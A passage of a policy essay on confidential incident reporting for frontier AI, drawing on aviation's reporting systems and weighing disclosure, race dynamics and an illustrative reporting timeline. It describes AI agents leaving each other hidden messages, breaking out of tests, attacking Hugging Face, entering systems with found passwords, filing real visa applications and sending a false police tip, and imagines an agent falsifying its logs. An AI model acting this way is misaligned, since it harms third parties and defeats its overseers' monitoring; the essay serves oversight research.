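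Public investigation can fall short too. According to a finding reported in Airways, investigators worldwide had released final reports on only about 58% of the airline accidents from 2020 to 2024, and about 41% of the fatal ones. The most recent investigations may need more time, but other airlines still have to wait for the lessons.

### Reporters who are easy to trace

The ASRS received 4,695 reports from airline and air taxi pilots in February 2026. Many crews could have noticed the concrete in Los Angeles. But only a few companies train frontier models, and perhaps only one team at OpenAI knew in May that agents were leaving each other messages in a package store. If a member of that team had reported it, her colleagues would have recognised the story even without her name.

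An alert can leave out the details of the incident, though. "Check whether your agents can leave each other messages in shared software stores" identifies neither the reporter nor the company, and any developer could have acted on it. OpenAI's managers might still have guessed where it came from, so the reporter would also need protection from dismissal. The recipient could hold the alert until several companies had reported something similar, but the warning might then be too late.

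### No licence to protect

A pilot who reports a mistake may avoid having her licence suspended. AI engineers don't need a licence, so the government can't offer them the same incentive. They have more to fear from their employers, and a government promise like the FAA's wouldn't bind those companies.

A legislature could forbid employers to punish someone for making a confidential report or to try to identify who made it. It could also reward companies for reporting, for example by lowering the fine for an incident they report promptly. Barring the use of reports in lawsuits, much as the law does with the NTSB's conclusions, would be a stronger incentive. Victims could still have a remedy if they were allowed to sue with evidence from other sources, just as the FAA can still act on a violation it discovers by itself.

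### Trade secrets and dangerous details

Pilots mostly report on runways, charts and widely used aircraft, details of which are rarely secret. An AI engineer explaining why a monitor failed might have to describe an unreleased model's design or training. Her company would object to sending those details to a reporting office whose staff might later work for a competitor, and the office's files would attract spies.

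Destroying original reports, as NASA does, would help keep secrets safe because the files couldn't be stolen later. But an AI report may need transcripts to be convincing, and experts may want to reread them when a similar case turns up. The recipient would have to choose between protecting secrets and being able to check its earlier conclusions. Some alerts would also be dangerous to publish. A detailed account of how an agent escaped could help someone else's agent do the same, a risk that doesn't arise when an aviation alert gives the location of a confusing taxiway.

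### Disagreement about near misses and their causes

Pilots largely agree that two aircraft have had a near miss when they pass too close to each other, but AI researchers have a less clear idea of what counts as one. When Astra used a service's secret key to read Slack messages in a simulation, one engineer might have called it a near miss and another a successful test.

A precise definition of an incident matters less when reports are voluntary. The ASRS accepts anything someone considers worth reporting, however minor it looks, and its analysts decide what is important. A reporting system for AI could do the same and publish examples over time. A precise definition is necessary when a company can break the law by not reporting, as with the incident reports that California's SB 53 requires, or when an investigator needs to know which cases it may open.

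Finding the causes of AI incidents is a harder problem. NASA's approach is based on the assumption that the best way to learn why people made a mistake is to ask them. The engineer who reports an AI incident often can't say why the model acted as it did, and the model's explanation may be false. Outside investigators had to correct even OpenAI's first account of why its agents attacked Hugging Face. A new model may also have replaced the one in the report by the time anyone understands what went wrong.

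But much of what went wrong in 2026 involved people and ordinary software, such as a dismissed alert and a warning sent to a general inbox. Aviation has decades of experience with failures of this kind, and investigators could study them without first working out why models misbehave.

### Databases and reporting schemes for AI

The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, was partly inspired by aviation. Anyone can submit an incident for editors to review, but most of the material comes from the press. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a monitor that gathers incidents automatically from news articles. Both help researchers find similar cases. Neither would have recorded the agents' message board in May, because no journalist knew about it, and their totals depend on what journalists find interesting.

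MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, started a scheme in 2024 that is closer to the ASRS. Organisations send it reports of security incidents involving AI, and it removes identifying details before sharing the reports with other participants. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced in 2025 that its member companies had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities. In both cases, the information normally comes from an organisation, so neither would do much to help an engineer whose managers want to keep an incident quiet.

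Airlines have had similar trouble with their own reporting programmes. NASA's paper on confidential reporting warns that fear of liability can distort a company's inquiry and that the company may suppress information that makes it look bad. Most airline programmes partly address this by sharing their data with the ASRS. AI developers could likewise send copies of internal reports to an outside body, preferably automatically, so that no manager has to approve each one.

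*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, by Shayne Longpre and colleagues (2025), is about outside researchers who find flaws in models already on the market. These researchers may violate a company's terms of use by testing its safeguards, and risk losing their accounts or being sued. The paper proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, company programmes that accept reports about all kinds of flaws and promise not to sue researchers who follow the rules, and a shared centre that passes reports to every developer affected. The shared centre is important because a trick that gets past one model's safeguards often works on others.

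*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* also supports legal protection for outside evaluators and a system for reporting harm that AI causes after release. These measures would help a university researcher with a customer account a lot, but they would help much less with information inside a developer, because a customer can't see training records or an unreleased model.

### Who could investigate an AI accident

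In 2016 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board, modelled partly on the NTSB, but Congress never created one. The United States did set up a similar body for computer security in 2022, the Cyber Safety Review Board. Its members came from government and industry, and it had no subpoena power. Microsoft cooperated with the board's review of a Chinese break-in to the company's email service, and the board's severe 2024 report concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the break-in. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members while they were investigating another Chinese hacking campaign.

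The report on Microsoft shows that an investigator without subpoena power can still publish unwelcome findings about a large company. But the board depended on Microsoft's cooperation, and on a department that could end the board's work at any time.

| System or proposal | Who runs it, or would | What it could compel |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | A non-profit | Nothing |
| OECD monitor | An intergovernmental organisation | Nothing |
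| MITRE's incident sharing | A non-profit that works for the US government | Nothing |
| Frontier Model Forum's agreement | An industry body | Nothing by law; members have agreed to share |
| Longpre and colleagues' proposal | Developers, with a shared centre to pass on reports | Nothing without a new law |
| Cyber Safety Review Board, 2022–2025 | The Department of Homeland Security | Nothing |
| National Algorithms Safety Board | An independent board | Whatever Congress allowed |
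| NTSB, for comparison | An independent federal agency | Testimony, records and access to wreckage |

METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack is the closest the AI industry has come to an NTSB inquiry, but it depended on OpenAI's permission. An investigator with a subpoena could have asked who saw the warnings in May and June and why the tests continued, and could have published the answers without OpenAI's approval.

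Regulators such as the European Commission have some of these powers, but they can also punish a company, as the FAA can punish a pilot. Anthropic's draft federal bill would send incident reports to a department that could ask a judge to stop a model. That may be reasonable for mandatory company reports, but an engineer deciding whether to report her own mistake would have much the same doubts as pilots did in 1975.

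## Combining the channels and deciding what stays confidential

In aviation, NASA collects confidential reports from pilots, and the NTSB publishes its findings on crashes. AI has no such division of work, and many governments have no rules on reporting AI incidents. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) contains 105 entries on serious incident reporting, 78 of which record that a rule is missing. However, several proposals describe most of such a system, differing mainly on who should receive which information.

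### How the main proposals divide information

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* starts with the public, because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice that a technology causes harm. It argues that companies can publish what their competitors already know with little harm to themselves, and can give the government more sensitive commercial information if officials keep it secure. It recommends requiring developers to report incidents and letting users report them voluntarily. Agencies could then pass anonymised findings to other companies.

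In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt and colleagues sort information by subject. Only the government would learn how a company develops and deploys a model. Information about risks and safeguards would also go to other developers and independent experts. The paper acknowledges that these categories overlap. A better way to make a model follow instructions is both a safeguard and a selling point, so it is unclear whether rivals should hear about it.

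*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) covers models that employees use inside the company. It lists questions for developers to answer, such as whether a model typically works unsupervised for minutes or days, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Developers would report a few test scores after every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever came first. Under such a rule, publication would still have been due after the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra was cancelled.

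On October 16, 2026, three US agencies (the technical standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency, and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA) published voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the practices define a control incident as significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. A near-miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. Neither definition requires harm, so the message board that OpenAI's agents built in May would probably have counted.

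Hoefer (2026) gives another example in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. An Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there between May and August. The model had left its test environment, though without hacking anything.

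The table compares the four proposals. A dash means that the proposal doesn't single out that group.

| Proposal | Public | Government | Evaluators and experts | Affected parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* | Most facts about safety practices, testing and use | Sensitive commercial details and incident reports | Access and legal protection for independent testing | Early notice of a flaw, for those who can fix it |
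| Kolt and colleagues | – | Everything reported | Risks and safeguards | – |
| Charnock and colleagues | Summaries, some after a short delay | Sensitive details | Sensitive details, under confidentiality agreements | – |
| Federal practices | Details where appropriate, as early as feasible | Incidents and near-misses | Access to assess controls and monitoring | Notice of the incident |

Only the federal practices provide for telling every affected party about an incident, according to the Russian summary *США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026). But companies are free to ignore these practices. A bill by Representative Nathaniel Moran would require companies to report incidents to the Department of Commerce within seven days of discovery and to update their reports as they learned more, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting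 Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. In the most serious cases, Commerce would have 48 hours to tell congressional leaders.

### Details that help attackers

Published details can help attackers, and Charnock and colleagues mention that a misaligned model could also use a description of its safeguards to evade them.

A summary removes most of this danger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* considers general descriptions safe, especially of risks already demonstrated in other models. But readers cannot check a summary. Someone who reads that "an agent misused a software store" has to trust the company about how serious that was.

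Delaying disclosure works well for a repairable flaw, because the details become much less useful to attackers after the repair. But some AI weaknesses have no patch. Nobody can quickly remove a model's general tendency to look for forbidden shortcuts, so a delay that lasts until the repair might never end. A fixed date, after which the company must justify any further secrecy, would prevent this. Some material should stay secret indefinitely, and *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) gives model weights as an example.

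A trusted recipient can see everything immediately and check the company's summary against it. But spies will target the recipient, and outsiders can't tell what it does with the information. For example, the Future of Life Institute found it unclear how members of the Frontier Model Forum use their agreement to share information about dangers.

### What rivals learn about each other

Openness might also make companies race harder. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) warns that if a developer publishes the results of a dangerous-capability test, competitors may learn that they are behind and sacrifice safety to catch up. The main analysis of this problem is a mathematical model that the research organisation GovAI presented in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager published a later version of the model in *Uncertainty, Information,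 and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023).

Two states compete to build a powerful technology. Each starts with a research capability *x*, drawn at random from a range that both know, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. If a state wins, *s* is the probability that its technology works without a disaster. Safety slows it down, so its performance in the race is *k* = *x* − *s*. State 1 wins with probability

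e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂)),

where *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. When *m* is 0, the winner is a matter of luck. When *m* is 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a state a 65% chance of winning, and a lead of 0.5 gives it about 95%.

A state receives 1 if it wins without a disaster and 1 − *η* if its rival does, where *η* is the enmity between them. Both states receive 0 if there is a disaster. When *η* is 0.9, losing is almost as bad as a disaster, so both states are tempted to take risks.

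Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three situations:

- **Unknown:** Neither state knows any capability, even its own. This is never more dangerous than private information, because a state that can't tell whether it is ahead has little reason to gamble.
- **Private:** Each state knows only its own capability. Weak states cut safety because they expect a stronger rival, even when the rival is equally weak.
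- **Public:** Both states know both capabilities. If they are far apart, the race relaxes. If they are close, both cut safety drastically.

Whether public or private information is more dangerous depends on *m*. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public information is riskier when *m* is above about 6, and private information is riskier below that. In the extreme case where any lead is decisive, a closer race is more dangerous because the leader chooses a safety level equal to the gap in capability divided by *η*, up to a maximum of 1. With *η* at 0.9, a gap of 0.09 gives a safety level of 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster, while a gap of 0.9 or more gives complete safety.

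The Cold War offers examples of both effects. In the late 1950s the United States believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and hurried to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and learned that the Soviets had 4, so accurate information might have calmed that race. In 1957, when the two countries' satellite programmes were close, the public launch of Sputnik intensified the race between them.

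Developers know roughly how capable their own models are, so the first situation doesn't apply, and the choice is between private and public information. Nobody has measured *m* for AI, but Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a technology improves on an existing one and progress is predictable. That describes recent AI fairly well, which is a reason to keep the test scores of unreleased models confidential for a while.

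It is a much weaker reason to hide accidents, because the three situations vary what rivals know about capability but not what they know about each other's failures. A summary of how an agent entered a server with a leftover password reveals little about how capable the agent is. A report that it broke into a well-protected browser in 29 hours reveals a lot, so that detail might go to a regulator first and to the public some months later. The drawback of the delay is that the public would learn about the capability after the company had been using it.

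The basic model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues include the loser's safety too, the race becomes more dangerous, because each state bears the full burden of its own caution but controls only part of the risk. That version seems closer to the situation in 2026, when agents from several companies broke out of their tests. Racing may also contribute to secrecy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that competition will make developers more secretive and public debate about the risks harder.

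### Candour and overload

Employees who expect a lawyer or a journalist to read their words will write less. Hoefer points out that a candid incident report describes what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew. These details help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as they help other companies prevent the next incident.

Delay does little here because a lawsuit can come years later. A summary without names protects individual engineers, but it may omit who saw which warning, which was the most useful part of the Hugging Face story. Giving the report to a trusted recipient works better if the law keeps the report out of court but still allows the underlying logs and messages as evidence. Even then, victims would have to reconstruct from raw records what the company had already explained to the recipient.

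Officials can also receive so many reports that they miss the important ones. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns that reporting systems in other fields have suffered from criteria that were too broad. It recommends starting with a narrow set of harms and widening it later. The federal practices, by contrast, invite reports of near-misses from the beginning.

Different deadlines would reconcile the two. Incidents that reach an outsider could go to officials at once, and near-misses could go in a monthly batch. Reviewing even 2,000 near-misses a year, at an hour each, would take only about one full-time analyst, though the serious ones would need far more work. Batching would also delay warnings. A team at OpenAI noticed the agents' message board about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, so a monthly report would have arrived before the attack, but perhaps only days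 before.

### An illustrative design

The following design is an illustration. No country has adopted it, and its deadlines are choices that others could reasonably make differently.

On day 0, a model that a developer uses only internally finds an old password in some code and uses it to enter a payroll company's server. On day 6, a monitor flags the activity. The developer must then report it to an incident office. This office is a government body that employs AI specialists and can demand records, but it leaves penalties to another agency.

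| Deadline | Who learns | In what detail |
|---|---|---|
| Day 7 | The payroll company | Which server, when, which password, what the agent is known to have done, and whom to call |
| Day 7 | The incident office | The same notice, plus which model it was and whether the agent has stopped |
| Day 7 | The embedded evaluator | The unedited logs |
| Day 9 | The incident office | What the model had access to, which safeguards failed, and whether similar cases have turned up |
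| Day 14 | Other developers, from the office | The weakness to look for, without names |
| Day 20 | The public | The developer's name, the kind of system the agent entered, any known harm, and whether the incident is over |
| Day 36 | The office and the evaluator | The causes, who saw which warning, and the developer's own estimate of the risk |
| Day 96 | The public | The evaluator's report, with every redaction marked |

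The first steps resemble those in NIS2, an EU cybersecurity law that *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) describes. NIS2 requires a warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and generally a final report within a month. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) leaves open how much a first report should explain about causes. In this design, the first report doesn't explain causes, because the payroll company can change a password without knowing why the agent used it. Some early notices will be false alarms, so the payroll company will occasionally spend an evening responding to one unnecessarily.

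Two weeks from detection to a short public notice is not hurried. According to CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, American public companies have four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident once they decide it is important to investors. If outsiders need to protect themselves, for example because the agent copied bank details, the office announces the incident immediately. The payroll company may publish whenever it likes, so the developer cannot control the timing alone.

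Three parties check the developer's account. The payroll company compares it with its own server's records. The TechRadar article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, recommends such records as evidence because the receiving system creates them where the agent cannot reach them. The evaluator reads the developer's logs under terms described in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). The developer has a limited time to correct errors and request redactions, while the evaluator controls the text of her report and indicates whether any redaction affects her conclusions.

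The incident office compares both accounts with the developer's and can ask for more information. It needs this power because a developer's report may leave too much out. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the European Union's AI Office about the Hugging Face attack, and that the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Fischer and Presta add that it is still unclear whether the AI Act required OpenAI to report the attack, because the Commission's guidance that counts cybersecurity breaches as reportable incidents isn't binding.

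The engineer who sees the alert on day 6 also needs a way to report it without going through her manager. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes a laboratory where staff report worrying model behaviour on an internal chat platform and can report rule-breaking anonymously, but neither route reaches anyone outside the company. In the illustration, the office gives every report a receipt number, and the developer must show it to the staff who raised the concern. If the engineer has no number by day 8, she may call the office herself. The law protects her whatever her job title, even if she is a contractor or the incident turns out not to be reportable. Under SB 53, she could not have found out whether her company had filed anything.

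### When the company stays silent

Now suppose the manager decides on day 6 that the agent was only doing an authorised exercise, and the company tells nobody. The engineer calls the office on day 8. The office warns the payroll company the same day, but the warning is one day late.

If she is afraid to call, the evaluator may still find the incident, but probably not quickly. An evaluator who reads a random 5% of the model's runs has a 5% chance of catching a single bad run, and about a 64% chance of catching behaviour that recurs in 20 runs. The payroll company might notice the intrusion itself, as Hugging Face did, or miss it, as the operators of Australia's Medicare portal did. A journalist would normally learn of it only if one of these people talked.

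The design therefore has several channels besides the company's own report, but a single cause can disable several of them at once, as with any redundant channels.

| Common cause | What it disables | What can still work |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor flags the activity | The company's report and the engineer's call | The payroll company's records, the evaluator's random sample |
| The agent falsifies its own logs | The company's report and the evaluator's review | The payroll company's records |
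| The company's lawyers can veto any disclosure | The company's report and the evaluator's publication | The engineer's call, the payroll company |
| Colleagues have lost their jobs for talking to outsiders | The engineer's call and staff conversations with the evaluator | The evaluator's direct access to logs |
| The legal definition excludes the incident | The company's duty and the office's power to demand records | The engineer's call, the evaluator, the payroll company |
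| The incident office is understaffed or under political pressure | The warnings to other developers and the follow-up | The direct notice to the payroll company, the evaluator's report |

The first two rows show why the payroll company's records are especially valuable, yet the designs legislators have considered mostly neglect them. A government could make such records more useful by helping small organisations keep them and running a phone line for anyone who suspects that an AI agent has entered their system.

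Such a line would also cover cases with no developer to report them. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, point out that researchers at the University of Toronto showed in June 2026 that freely available models could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads from one device to the next. When somebody runs a downloaded model on their own machine, the company that trained it has no logs, and embedded evaluators and corporate whistleblowers can't help either.

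### Measuring whether the system works

A government can have every institution in this design and still learn nothing, so measures of results are also necessary. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses six indicators to judge a country's incident reporting. Four concern whether the rules and channels exist, such as an official place to report and explicit coverage of near-misses, and a country could meet all four without ever receiving a report. The other two concern whether officials have published records of handling specific incidents and whether they have responded to incidents in public databases.

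One such measure is the number of days from detection to notice, which the incident office could calculate from timestamps. A developer could improve its score by sending an empty notice quickly, so the office should ask recipients whether they could act on what they received. The developer could also claim that it detected an incident only when a senior manager confirmed it. Counting from the first automated alert or employee message would prevent this.

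A score based on honest reporting can still mislead. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police on July 18. According to the TechRadar article, the incident went undetected for 72 days, and Hoefer's account suggests that the police heard about it soon after the company noticed. Anthropic would score well on the days from detection to notice, although the police waited more than two months. The office should therefore also publish the time from event to detection. Otherwise, a company could get an excellent score by installing poor monitors and promptly reporting the few incidents they caught.

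A university or a non-profit database could calculate the share of incidents first revealed by someone other than the developer, which would show whether outsiders depend on luck to learn of them. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) recommends public support for such databases so they can cross-check what companies report. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has urged its government to make sure it learns of new kinds of AI harm through incident reports and not from the news.

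A developer could lower this share by publishing trivial incidents. If outsiders revealed 4 of its 10 incidents, announcing 30 blocked attempts to open a website would lower the share from 40% to 10%. Counting only incidents that reached an outside party would prevent this. The share can also be low because outsiders rarely notice incidents. If a company's victims never detected anything, it could score zero by reporting a single incident.

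Comparing two lists would be more informative. Suppose a developer reports 60 incidents in a year, and evaluators, victims and security researchers independently find 20, of which 15 are among the 60. The developer has reported 75% of the incidents that outsiders found, which suggests a total of around 80. This estimate assumes that the incidents outsiders find are typical. They probably aren't, since victims are more likely to notice a noisy attack, and the developer has more reason to report an incident it expects others to discover, so the true total is probably higher.

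Current counts are too rough for such a calculation. The TechRadar article says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions by agents between July and October 2026, but its author's own tally is most likely over 80. He sells protection against security incidents, and the two figures may count different things. A shared definition, like the one in the federal practices, would make them comparable.

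A gap between a developer's internal and published risk estimates would reveal that the published ones had been diluted. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes how ExxonMobil's researchers predicted global warming fairly accurately while the company publicly presented climate projections as speculative. In the space shuttle programme, engineers' and managers' estimates of the risk of failure differed by a factor of about 1,000. If outsiders had seen either gap, they would have had a warning years before anyone could tell who was right.

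An embedded evaluator could measure the gap between an AI company's published risk estimates and its staff's own by asking staff anonymously for the probability of a defined event, such as an agent entering an outside system without permission in the next 12 months. If the median answer were 30% and the company had published 5%, she could report a sixfold gap without revealing any technical detail. Companies could respond by publishing words such as "low" instead of numbers, by choosing which employees she could ask, or by discouraging staff from writing estimates down, as tobacco industry lawyers did with their seminars on "caution in writing". So the evaluator would need to choose the sample herself and collect the answers on her own form. A company could still close the gap by persuading its staff to be more optimistic, so after a few years she should compare both estimates with the number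 of incidents that happened.
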